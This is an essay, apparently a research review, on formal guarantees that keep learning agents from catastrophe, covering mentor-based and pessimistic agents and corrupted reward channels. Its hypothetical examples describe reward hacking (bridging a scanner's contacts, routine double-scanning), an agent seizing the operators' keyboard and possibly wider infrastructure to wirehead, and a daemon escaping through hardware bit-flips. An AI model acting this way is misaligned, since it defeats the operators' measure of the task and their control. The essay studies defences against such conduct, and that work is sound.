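The proof assumes only that the agent can reach every state from the starting state. This allows traps, which the agent can enter but not leave. A commenter on the 2017 post suspected that the result required the agent to be able to reach every state from every other, which would rule out traps.

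A more serious limitation is that a sane mentor must already be able to handle any emergency. Suppose a catastrophe has some chance of striking at every step until someone averts it. Each wasted step then lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and a sane mentor never lowers it. So the mentor would have to take the best possible action every time, and the agent could not help with any danger the mentor couldn't handle.

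Later in 2017 Kosoy addressed this with a version for catastrophe mitigation, which divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where the catastrophe may still happen, and safe ones, where it has been averted. The mentor still has to be sane in safe states. In dangerous states, it may do something disastrous with probability δ at each step, and the environment may also turn disastrous with probability δ. Apart from these lapses, the mentor must not ruin the chance of reaching a safe state and must take the right action with probability above ε.

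When the catastrophe is likely to strike well within the agent's horizon, and the best policy needs only a small part of the horizon to avert it, the regret is at most of the order of

δ · τ^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(−3/4),

where τ is the expected number of steps that the best policy takes to reach safety. Suppose the horizon is 10¹² steps, δ is 10⁻¹¹ and τ is 16. If nobody acts, the catastrophe will almost certainly strike within the horizon, since the expected wait is only a tenth as long. The bound on the regret is nevertheless 0.02, up to a constant factor.

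In Kosoy's example, someone must enter and confirm the right code of *n* binary digits, as on a keypad. Until then, a catastrophe strikes with probability δ at every step, and confirming a wrong code causes one immediately. The mentor adds and deletes digits at random but has some ability to judge a finished code. It confirms the right one with probability ε and a wrong one only with probability δ, and otherwise deletes a digit. Kosoy sets δ to about *n*⁻⁵. Alone, the mentor needs about 2ⁿ steps to find the right code. For *n* = 100, that is roughly 10³⁰ steps, while a catastrophe is likely within about 10¹⁰, so the mentor almost certainly fails. The agent instead takes a candidate code from one of its hypotheses, types it in and lets the mentor decide whether to confirm it. As *n* grows, the agent's probability of catastrophe shrinks at least as fast as *n*^(−1/4), up to a constant factor.

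MIRI describes this version as a way to handle catastrophes that the mentor could not handle alone. In the example, the agent contributes a list of candidate codes that stays the same length however long the codes become. The theorem holds N fixed, so it would give no such guarantee for an agent that had to consider all 2ⁿ codes.

### Surviving every round

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) set aside reward and ask only whether the agent can avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each round the agent receives an input, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or queries the mentor. The round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent should maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

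Small risks compound over many rounds. With a 0.1% risk per round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

Most theorems about online learning only make the average loss per round go to zero, which is far too weak here. If an agent with T rounds ahead of it keeps its risk to 1/√T per round, its average risk goes to zero as T grows. But for T = 10,000 the risk is 1% per round, and the chance of survival is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even a risk of 1/T per round leaves the chance of survival at about 37% for every large T, as in the example of 1,000 rounds at 0.1%. The total risk over all rounds has to shrink to zero as T grows. If the risk per round is T^(−3/2), for example, the total is 1/√T, and the agent survives 10,000 rounds with probability 99%. The total cannot fall within a single run, but it is smaller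 for longer runs because the designers know T in advance and make the agent more careful when T is larger.

Plaut and colleagues define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the agent's. The agent never observes a payoff, because in the real world one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its only feedback is the mentor's action in the rounds when it asks for help.

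To learn anything about inputs it has not asked about, the agent needs some link between inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did on a similar input, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two inputs. Suppose the mentor has said to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the agent now sees a 3.1 mm spot that is otherwise the same. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, ignoring the new spot adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk, compared with doing what the mentor would do.

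Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent will either ask the mentor for help in a fixed share of all rounds, however long it runs, or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and a separate coin flip decides which. The risk is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section gives no information about any other, so the agent has to guess in sections where it hasn't asked.

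Suppose an agent makes 1,000 queries over a million rounds, with 10,000 sections and L = 1. At least 9,000 sections get no query, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong guess lowers its chance of survival by only 0.0025% on average, but it makes about 450,000 of them, so its overall chance of survival is about 1 in 75,000.

The mentor in this proof is unlearnable because its behaviour in each section is arbitrary. The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. The class must meet one of two standard conditions. The first is a finite Littlestone dimension, which means a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes on policies from the class, even if an adversary picks every input. The second, weaker condition is a finite VC dimension, which means there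 is a limit to how many inputs the class can label in every possible way. Under this condition, the inputs must also be partly random, so that an adversary cannot aim at exact values. Rules of the form "treat every spot above a certain size", with the size unknown, meet only the VC condition.

Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and query rate both go to zero as T grows. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and keeps the number of mistakes low. It occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep the predictions accurate. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for a similar input on which the mentor took the same action, and it asks the mentor if none is close enough. This check limits the regret from each mistake.

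### From survival to reward

An agent that does nothing may survive, so in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Plaut and colleagues went on to ask whether an agent can also do its job well. In their setting, the agent's actions affect which states it reaches later, some states are traps, and there may be infinitely many states. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same start, minus the agent's total reward. An agent that enters Hell when its mentor would have gone to Heaven loses almost one point of reward per step.

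The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with any algorithm that predicts the correct action well when it is told the answer after every round. The first reduction adapts this algorithm to learn the answer in only a random sample of rounds. It then makes more mistakes, but still few enough. The second reduction adds the search for a similar case, which produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. Each mistake now adds at most L times the distance that the agent tolerates to the risk, so the total risk is at most this amount multiplied by the number of mistakes.

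The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. It shows that an agent with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the guarantee holds for every admissible payoff function at once. The proof can therefore use any admissible payoff function chosen after the run, and it uses one that captures the chance of moving to particular states. The guarantee then implies that the agent visits much the same states as the mentor would have. The agent's total regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in avoiding catastrophe. If the regret in avoiding catastrophe is T^(−1/4), the total regret in reward is at most about T^(3/4), and the average loss per step goes to zero.

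Avoiding catastrophe implies high reward only for an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every environment that satisfies the assumptions. Avoiding it in one particular environment does not generally bring high reward there.

The rates depend heavily on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The number of queries grows like T^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), and so does the regret in reward, up to logarithmic factors. For one dimension the exponent is 3/4, which, ignoring constant factors, allows queries in about 0.6% of a billion rounds. For ten dimensions the exponent is 21/22, which allows queries in about 39% of them. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the agent hardly becomes self-sufficient in high dimensions, and they suggest starting it with recorded data. They also assume that the agent can measure the distance between states perfectly.

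Kosoy's setting avoids the problem of dimensions because it has finitely many states, so in principle the agent can learn about each one separately. It also permits a stronger conclusion, since Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy, while the Berkeley group compares the agent with the mentor.

A later paper from the same group, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), studies a simpler problem with two actions and no mentor, in which a single action can do unlimited damage. The agent abstains when the risk is too great.

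### Whose idea of harm

The four settings differ in what they treat as harm and in how much of it the agent can see.

| Setting | What counts as harm | Who knows what counts as harm | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Losing reward that was attainable in the long run | The agent, which has the reward of every state from the start; the mentor avoids traps by assumption | The state and its reward; the mentor's action after a deferral |
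| Catastrophe mitigation | Entering a corrupt state, or losing long-run reward once safe | The agent has hypotheses about which states are corrupt, and these must agree on the reward everywhere else; the mentor has to favour the right action only slightly | Observations, from which it can compute the reward in uncorrupted states; the mentor's action after a deferral |
| Avoiding catastrophe | A lower chance of survival than the mentor's | Only the mentor, through its choice of actions | The input; the mentor's action after a query; never the payoff |
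| Irreversible dynamics | A lower total reward than the mentor's | Only the mentor, through its choice of actions | The state; the mentor's action after a query; never the reward |

In the Berkeley group's two settings, the agent has to match the mentor's behaviour, even if the mentor is wrong about harm or cannot say what it is. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the guarantee permits the agent about the same chance. Plaut and colleagues therefore argue that dangerous applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI at all.

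## Does the guarantee depend on the reward being right?

Some of the theorems depend entirely on the reward, and others do not involve the real reward at all. A regret bound measures harm as lost reward, so it protects people only to the extent that the reward reflects what they want. The safety theorems for pessimistic agents instead measure harm against precedent, and limit the chance that the agent is the first to cause a given event.

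### Harm measured in reward

Suppose the designers of the chemical-plant agent reward it for keeping the number of alarms low. Running the plant well earns 0.6 at every step, and a destroyed plant earns 1 because it sets off no alarms. An agent that always runs the plant well has a regret of 0.4 relative to the best policy. An agent can get its regret down to 0.01 only by destroying the plant with a probability of at least 97.5%, so a tight regret bound under this reward would prove that the agent is dangerous.

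Kosoy's theorems bound regret relative to the best policy, but they require a sane mentor, and Kosoy defines sanity by the same reward. A mentor who would never destroy the plant is not sane by the alarm count, because a sane mentor must take the best-paying action with probability greater than ε. The theorem then no longer applies, and the designers have no guarantee at all. (Some of Kosoy's versions do allow the reward to be wrong in corrupt states.)

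The performance results for the two pessimistic agents compare each agent with its mentors instead of the best policy, so a wrong reward does not force the agent to misbehave. But the results only set a minimum for performance as measured by that reward, so an agent that destroys the plant and collects 1 at every step easily satisfies them. Plaut and colleagues' agents never observe a payoff, so they have no reward signal to be wrong, and their guarantee depends entirely on the mentor.

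### Harm measured by precedent

The precedent results are Theorem 11 and Corollary 12 of Cohen and Hutter and the safety corollary of Ebtekar and Cohen. The real reward does not appear in any of their statements.

Reward enters the proof of Theorem 11 through an imaginary environment, a copy of the real one in which all rewards are 0 once the event has happened. The real reward after the event makes no difference. Suppose the plant agent has only two world-models. The true model has a weight of 0.999 and predicts that pressing the button will destroy the plant and earn a reward of 1 forever. The other is the imaginary copy, with a weight of 0.001. Running the plant is worth 0.6 in both. An ordinary Bayesian agent presses the button because it expects 0.999 from it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9995 has to keep both models. Its worst case is 0 for pressing the button and 0.6 for running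 the plant, so it runs the plant.

This agent is almost certain of the truth, including what the button does and that pressing it would earn reward, yet the agent doesn't press it. The proof applies whether an agent would press the button out of curiosity or as the last step of a long plan. Theorem 11 limits what a well-informed agent does in pursuit of a wrong reward, as well as what an agent does while it lacks knowledge. It is therefore a counterexample to the narrow reading, on which exploration-safety guarantees limit an agent only while it lacks knowledge.

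A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the agent's safety still depends on ignorance, because the agent holds back only because of the remaining 0.1%. That is true, but learning does not remove this doubt. However much else the agent learns, the imaginary copy keeps its weight relative to the truth until the event happens. The design therefore keeps the agent permanently unsure about every simple event that has no precedent, and the defender's point does not reduce the set of harms that the theorem covers.

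In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) count a harm as a side effect of the reward if it would occur even when an oracle supplied the best policy for that reward. They leave harm caused by the learning algorithm to the field of safe exploration. Under this boundary, which is the usual one, the destroyed plant is a side effect of the reward and not an exploration accident, even though an exploration theorem covers it.

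Ebtekar and Cohen say that their agent prevents catastrophic reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in the reward. The first time a simple catastrophic event occurs, a mentor immediately takes over and can shut the agent down. Their performance theorem requires that real rewards never be negative, but their safety theorem makes no assumption about them.

| Result | What it compares the agent with | What remains if the reward is wrong |
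|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's regret bounds | The best attainable reward | A bound on the wrong quantity, or no bound if the mentor no longer counts as sane |
| Performance results for both pessimistic agents | The mentors' reward | A floor on the wrong quantity |
| Plaut and colleagues' bounds | The mentor's survival or reward, which the agent never sees | The whole guarantee, because the agent uses no reward signal |
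| Theorem 11 (Cohen and Hutter) | Events that have already happened | The whole guarantee |
| Corollary 12 (Cohen and Hutter) | Actions that the mentor might take | The whole guarantee |
| Safety corollary (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Events that a mentor has already caused | The whole guarantee |

### An agent in a parcel depot

Precedent also has limits. Suppose an agent sorts parcels in a depot and earns one point for each scan the scanner registers. The designers want each parcel to end up in the right van, but they reward scans because they are easy to count. Picking up a parcel, scanning it and loading it takes four steps, so doing the job properly earns 0.25 points per step. The mentor is an experienced human sorter.

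The agent works out that bridging two contacts inside the scanner would make it register a scan at every step, which would quadruple the agent's reward. But nobody has ever bridged the contacts, and the event is simple to describe. If describing it takes 20 bits, the true environment has a prior weight of 0.5 and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, then β has to be within about 5 billionths of 1. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, L has to be about a million, ignoring the unknown constant. At these settings the theorems block the trick, even though none of the designers foresaw it or realized that scans were a poor measure of sorting.

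Now suppose the mentor once accidentally scanned the same parcel twice, and both scans counted. In the imaginary environment for "someone has just scanned a parcel twice", the reward should have dropped to 0. It didn't, so that environment's weight fell to zero permanently. The agent can now consider scanning every parcel twice, which takes five steps per parcel and earns two points, or 0.4 points per step. This raises the agent's reward by 60% but reduces the number of parcels it loads by 20%.

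A single slip does not necessarily permit all of this. "Someone has just scanned a parcel for the third time" and "someone has just scanned two parcels in a row twice each" are both still unprecedented, and only slightly harder to describe than the original slip. If β is high enough to cover them, the agent has to wait for the mentor to do these things too. If β only just covers the first double scan, the theorem no longer prevents the agent from making double scans a routine, and the reward encourages it to.

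### How protection fades with repetition

For the Golden Handcuffs agent, Ebtekar and Cohen calculate how many precedents it takes. If the agent itself causes the *n*th occurrence of an event E, then

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K(E) + C).

The right-hand side is the safety margin, which is L divided by the minimum value needed to block the first occurrence. A margin of 1 blocks only the first occurrence, a margin of 10 blocks the first two, a margin of 100 blocks the first nine, and a margin of a million blocks about the first 6,280.

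The number *n* counts every occurrence, including those that mentors cause. Suppose a mentor runs the depot for an initial period and accidentally double-scans five parcels a day. A margin of 100 is used up in 20 days, while a margin of a million lasts about 548 years. The agent may then add double scans of its own. Because these also count towards *n*, the bound never restricts this event again.

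When the reward is right, it makes sense for protection to fade, because something a careful mentor does every day is probably harmless. But when the reward is wrong, the agent can learn from a mentor's occasional mistakes that such actions are survivable and earn high reward, without learning that they were mistakes.

Even an extremely pessimistic agent can act differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from the mentor as β approached 1, but they found a simple example in which it does not. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. Theorem 15 states that, at every β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1.

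The mentor's value in this example is 3/4, and the agent's value must eventually get arbitrarily close to that or exceed it. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts with tails and then alternates gets only about 0.737, because the better reward always comes one step later. So it can't alternate forever. Eventually, whenever it chooses tails, heads must pull ahead of tails within the next 48 steps. The long-run share of heads must therefore be at least 51%, and it could be much higher.

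Corollary 12 does not prevent this drift, because it rules out only actions that the mentor would never take, and the mentor takes both. Cohen and Hutter suggest that people might welcome the drift, since heads really is the better action. In the depot, the same tendency moves the agent from sorting towards double-scanning, because the agent optimizes the reward it has and precedent limits only which actions it can use.

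The coin example has another, odder consequence for an observer who suspects a slight bias towards heads and keeps a running tally. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% certain of a bias. With the agent involved, the observer eventually does, with probability 1. But reaching 99% certainty for the first time is a simple, unprecedented event, so by Theorem 11 a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cause it. Both theorems can hold only if the mentor causes it. The agent's choices bring the tally close to the threshold, and then an ordinary toss by the mentor takes it across.

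### Slow harm made of familiar steps

Many real harms build up this way. Suppose the depot's conveyor belt can run at top speed, which brings in more scans but wears out the brake. After 500 hours at top speed without a service, the brake is likely to fail and injure someone. The mentor sometimes runs the belt at top speed and sometimes puts off a service for a day, but has never let the belt run for more than 100 hours at top speed between services. Servicing the brake stops the belt and loses the agent points, so the agent has a reason to keep putting it off. Each step the agent takes towards the accident has a precedent in the mentor's behaviour.

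Theorem 11 can still help, because "the hours at top speed since the last service have just passed 128" is also an event. A program can calculate the total from the agent's own record of commands, and 128 is a simple number. If β is high enough to cover this event, the agent will probably not be the first to pass 128 hours, and so will probably not reach 500 either. The designers do not have to know that 500 is the dangerous level, because any sufficiently simple number between the mentor's record and 500 will work.

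This works only if the history contains the total. If the harm is instead a back injury to one of the people who load the vans, and the agent has no record of who they are or how long they have worked, no program can tell from the history when someone has passed a safe limit. The total may also be too complex. If the danger depends on a weighted sum of 40 sensor readings, and each weight takes 10 bits to write down, the event takes at least 400 bits to describe. Under the same assumptions as for the scanner trick, 1 − β would then have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹²³. A simpler event might happen to stop the agent first, but the designers could not count on it. As in the coin example, the agent may also bring the total to just under 128 hours, and the mentor may then push it past 128.

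The designers could try to name the harm itself, such as "the brake has failed", which is simple because a sensor detects it. But, as with the explosion at the chemical plant, the brake may give way while the mentor is in control, hours after the agent made the failure inevitable. The designers therefore need to block the action that will eventually cause the failure. In their online summary, Cohen and Hutter treat that action as a separate and possibly more complex event.

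A program can tell whether the brake has failed by reading one sensor, but to tell whether an action will lead to failure, it has to predict the future. If one step takes a second and each step has just two possible outcomes, the next ten minutes can unfold in about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ ways. A program that checked them all would exceed any polynomial time budget. Unless there is a shortcut, the event falls outside the theorem's scope, whatever the value of β. The definition also needs a time limit, because no program can determine in every case whether something will ever happen.

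The two agents need different resources to look ahead. In Theorem 11, the imaginary environment already contains a program for the real one. The check can reuse that program to look ahead, which lengthens the description only a little and mainly adds computing time. Ebtekar and Cohen's corollary has no time limit, but the event's complexity has to include whatever model of the depot the check uses, and every extra bit doubles L.

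The definition must also specify who acts after the agent's action. An action that would be disastrous if nobody acted afterwards may be harmless if the agent finishes what it started. Researchers working on impact measures have run into the same difficulty. Lindner and colleagues describe a measure that predicts an action's effects by assuming the agent does nothing afterwards, so an agent deciding whether to jump has to assess the jump as if it could not prepare to land. For the brake, the designers could ask whether it would fail even if the mentor took over now.

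### How close is pessimism to an impact measure?

In his 2020 comment on Cohen and Hutter's online summary, Rohin Shah doubted whether pessimism could be both safe and useful enough while ignoring human values. He had the same doubt about impact measures. Victoria Krakovna, who has designed impact measures, said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that an impact measure probably couldn't be both independent of values and useful.

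Pessimism resembles impact measures in that both try to prevent harm without defining it, and both have one number that sets the level of caution. Most impact measures subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a strength λ multiplied by how far the world has moved from some baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Pessimism shares some, but not all, of the main weaknesses of impact measures that Lindner and colleagues list.

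Doing nothing can be an unsafe baseline. A car that stops steering on a motorway will crash, so a penalty for departing from inaction would discourage the agent from steering when it needs to. The pessimistic agent avoids this problem because its standard is what has happened before, and steering has happened many times. An impact measure can also give an agent a reason to undo its own work. In one example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline. Theorem 11 creates no such incentive because it concerns only the first time something happens.

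Neither method distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The agent chooses a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless gases. A pessimistic agent would choose the reaction with the higher reward, toxic or not, if the mentor had used both, and would avoid both if the mentor had used neither.

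Setting the level of caution is also difficult in both cases. Designers of impact measures often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the useful range can be so narrow that they skip past it, going from an agent that does nothing to one that is dangerous. Theorem 11 is better in principle, because it gives a safe β for any stated level of complexity. But that β is so close to 1 that designers would be tempted to lower it by trial and error too.

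Shah's description of pessimism as independent of values is true of the formula but not of the precedents. A careful sorter and a reckless one would leave the agent with different sets of permitted events, reflecting what each cared about. The mentor's conduct therefore gives the agent some information about values, which a standard based on inaction does not. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) brings values in more directly. Its method, a descendant of impact measures, provably keeps the rate of violations near a chosen target, and the user defines what counts as a violation.

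Shah also worried that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor and so be useless. Taken literally, Corollary 7 rules this out, since the probability of deferring goes to zero at every β below 1. But the corollary does not say how long this takes. For the newer agent, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which low expected value brings in a mentor is at most

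L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)),

as long as real rewards are never negative. If γ is 0.99 and the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, protection against 10-bit events allows up to about 70 million such steps. A busy automated system could get through that many. Protection against 100-bit events allows about 8.8 × 10³⁴, which no depot will ever reach. The agent might need far fewer, because this is only an upper limit, but the theorem gives no assurance of that. So Shah's doubt is strongest for harms that take many bits to describe, and weakest for simple tricks such as bridging the scanner's contacts.

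## Can a wrong reward be treated as something the agent does not know?

The precedent theorems hold whether or not the reward is right, because they restrict every simple event that has never happened. Designers could also make the agent doubt the reward. A wrong reward would then be one more thing the agent does not know, and the methods that keep an ignorant agent safe might cover it too. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy argued about this in 2019.

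### Accident or intent

Shah summarized delegative reinforcement learning in the Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* (2019). He liked the idea of traps but wondered whether researchers needed to focus on them. He thought it "extremely unlikely" that an AI system would take an irreversible catastrophic action by accident, and he worried much more about a system that works against people and takes such an action on purpose.

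Kosoy answered in the comments that most "intentional" catastrophes can be seen as due to ignorance. Suppose the agent in the parcel depot bridges the contacts inside its scanner. To an onlooker, this is a deliberate move against the designers, but the agent also does not know that bridging the contacts makes the scan count useless as a measure of what the designers want. An agent can be unsure about such a fact if its hypotheses disagree about it, and the mentor's behaviour can then settle the question. Kosoy said much the same of malign hypotheses.

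In her method for corrupt states, each hypothesis must specify which states are corrupt, as well as how actions change the state. The designers rewrite every hypothesis, replacing the states it labels corrupt with an inescapable state where the reward is 0, and then run the usual delegative algorithm on the rewritten hypotheses. The rewriting turns corrupt states into traps, which the algorithm already avoids.

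Suppose the depot agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses, G and C. Both predict that bridging the contacts will make the scanner register a scan at every step. Under G, these scans are genuine, so bridging earns 1 point per step. Under C, they are corrupt, so after the rewriting, bridging earns 0 forever. A sane mentor would never bridge the contacts if C were true. If G were true, bridging would be the best action, so a sane mentor would do it at least 1% of the time if ε is 0.01.

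Whenever the agent draws G, it plans to bridge the contacts. The check shows that the mentor would never do this under C, so the agent defers, and the mentor picks up the next parcel. If the two hypotheses otherwise agree about the mentor's habits, each deferral lowers the weight of G relative to C by at least 1%. After at most 917 deferrals, the weight of G is below 0.0001. If that is the threshold η, the agent drops G and goes on sorting parcels, and no one has touched the contacts.

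### Which hypotheses the agent needs

Shah objected that the agent still maximizes one specific reward and cannot learn a different one. He saw little progress in a guarantee that requires the mentor to stay away from everywhere reward hacking could occur. Kosoy replied that staying away is the purpose of the method. She asked whether an agent should explore a state in which a person's brain has been scrambled to make them give high rewards. Shah agreed that it should not.

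Avoiding corrupt states is enough if the reward is right everywhere else and the mentor never enters a corrupt state. The depot mentor who once scanned a parcel twice breaks this condition. In Kosoy's model, the mentor never causes corruption, so one double scan by the mentor rules out every hypothesis in which double scans are corrupt, and the agent is free to scan every parcel twice. Kosoy acknowledged that real corruption comes in degrees and that a mentor would avoid most of it but not all. She called the model extremely simplified but still thought it was progress.

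Shah mainly objected that the agent must start with the right hypotheses. (He also worried that a mentor might not recognize a dangerous device, such as a self-replicating nanorobot.) Kosoy answered that the prior should be something like the universal prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones, or whatever efficient substitute a generally intelligent system would use. In her view, safety needs no prior beyond the one that capability already requires. A system powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe must already have sophisticated models of a world that includes people, so modelling the mentor adds little difficulty.

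Shah was not convinced, because he expected a real system's prior to contain many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both capable and safe. He also doubted that such a system would have an explicit prior. Kosoy replied that the prior need not be explicit, because by "prior" she means roughly the probability measure for which the algorithm has the best regret bound.

Kosoy's answer is convincing for the parts of a hypothesis that help to predict observations. A capable depot agent will have accurate models of scanners, contacts and people. But G and C predict the same scans, so an agent that only needs to predict scans has no reason to consider C. The two differ only in what they imply about the mentor. An agent can learn that a state is corrupt only because the designers assumed that the mentor avoids corrupt states, and being capable would not give the agent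 that assumption.

Kosoy named one main exception to her claim, non-Cartesian daemons, a term that *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* explains. A daemon here is an unwanted optimizer that arises inside a learning system, and a non-Cartesian daemon acts through channels other than the inputs and outputs the designers intended. It might exploit a security hole, or flip bits in the computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. The theorems assume that the agent affects the world only through the actions it selects. The algorithm checks only those actions, so it cannot stop a daemon that escapes through the hardware.

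### Two models of one keyboard

Cohen and Hutter give a related argument in an informal appendix, this time without a mentor. They imagine operators who evaluate the agent's work by typing a number at a keyboard. In one of the agent's world-models, K, the reward is whatever number the keyboard sends. In another, S, the reward is how satisfied the operators are. As long as the operators type numbers that match their satisfaction, K and S predict the same rewards, so the agent cannot tell them apart by working honestly.

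K implies that the agent should take over the keyboard, a behaviour known as wireheading. Cohen and Hutter add that an agent might have to take control of all existing infrastructure to do this successfully and permanently. S implies that taking over the keyboard would be a mistake, because it would not satisfy the operators.

They give no numbers, but suppose K has a weight of 0.9 and S has 0.1, and the two plans have the following values.

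| Plan | Value under K | Value under S | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the keyboard | 1 | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.05 |
| Work honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent seizes the keyboard, because doing so has an expected value of 0.905, compared with 0.8 for honest work. If it could hand the keyboard back, it would have even more reason to seize it, because it could test which model is right, then keep the keyboard if K is right and return to honest work if S is right. This would be worth almost 0.98.

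A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 has to keep both models, because K's weight alone does not reach 0.95. It compares the worst cases and works honestly. With β = 0.85, it keeps only K and seizes the keyboard. If S has a weight of only 0.01, K has 0.99, so the agent seizes the keyboard even at β = 0.95.

With only these two models, the agent keeps S if its weight is at least 1 − β. If the weight is above about 0.21, even the ordinary Bayesian agent works honestly. At β = 0.95, pessimism therefore changes the agent's behavior when S has a weight between 0.05 and about 0.21.

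This argument needs far less pessimism than Theorem 11. For the scanner trick, a 20-bit event, Theorem 11 required β to be within about 5 billionths of 1. Here β only has to be at least as large as the weight of K. Theorem 11 needs more pessimism because it relies on an artificial hypothesis with a tiny weight, while S is a natural explanation of the rewards and could have a large weight.

But no theorem establishes how large it is. Both models need a detailed simulation of the building in Oxford. K then reads a number from the simulated keyboard, whereas S has to compute how satisfied the simulated people are. If S needs 20 more bits than K to do this, and every extra bit halves the prior weight, S starts with about a millionth of K's weight, and 1 − β has to be about a millionth or less.

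S can also lose weight through ordinary accidents, because K is the accurate description of the reward signal. Suppose a satisfied operator hits the wrong key and sends a low number. If K gave this a 1% chance and S gave it 0.1%, the weight of S falls from 0.1 to about 0.011, and the agent with β = 0.95 seizes the keyboard. The artificial hypothesis in Theorem 11 cannot lose weight relative to the truth in this way.

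Cohen and Hutter describe their argument as a worrying informal argument followed by a reassuring one. They say that people should take the worrying one more seriously and require more rigour in the reassuring one. They offer their argument only as a plausible motivation for pessimism.

### What an agent cannot learn from its reward

Model S and hypothesis C each describe a specific way the reward could be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), studies agents that have no such hypothesis. Every state has a true reward and an observed reward, which differ in corrupt states. The agent sees only the observed reward, but regret depends only on the true one.

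"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

A symmetry explains the factor of one half. Every environment has a counterpart in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its average true rewards in the two add up to 1, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot could treat this reward as corrupt and bake cakes instead, but as far as it knows, the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one.

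Everitt and colleagues then add assumptions that make the problem easier. High true rewards are common, and the agent knows that at most *q* states are corrupt. It can reach every state from every other and stay in any state, so there are no traps. The researchers compare an agent that maximizes the observed reward with one that treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximizes the expected true reward. In the worst environments, both lose an average of 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, this is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

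The second agent's failure is more surprising. After visiting every state, it settles in one whose observed reward it considers the best sign of a high true reward. In an unlucky environment, that state is corrupt and its true reward is 0. The agent stays there forever, and no later observation corrects it. This is a worst-case result that assumes the agent's beliefs eventually rank one state above all the others, so such an agent may do well in many other environments.

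This agent has explored everything without an accident. Its failure can fairly be called ignorance, since it does not know which states are corrupt, but calling it that does not help because the agent has no way to find out.

To treat a wrong reward as something it does not know, an agent needs a second source of information about the reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's average regret goes to zero if it can check the reward of every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. Here *q* is the largest number of states that can give false reports, so in the second case most of the reports are correct.

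Their smallest example has two states, of which at most one is corrupt. Suppose the agent can observe both states' rewards from either state, and from each it sees 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. These must be the true rewards, because if either were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt. An agent that sees only the reward of the state it is in gets the same two numbers, but it can rule out only one possibility, that the first state's true reward is 1 and the second's is 0.

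A mentor can provide this kind of check. When the depot mentor leaves the contacts alone, the agent gets evidence about the bridged state while still in a safe state. In Kosoy's model, all the agent's evidence comes from uncorrupted states, because neither the agent nor the mentor is supposed to enter a corrupt one.

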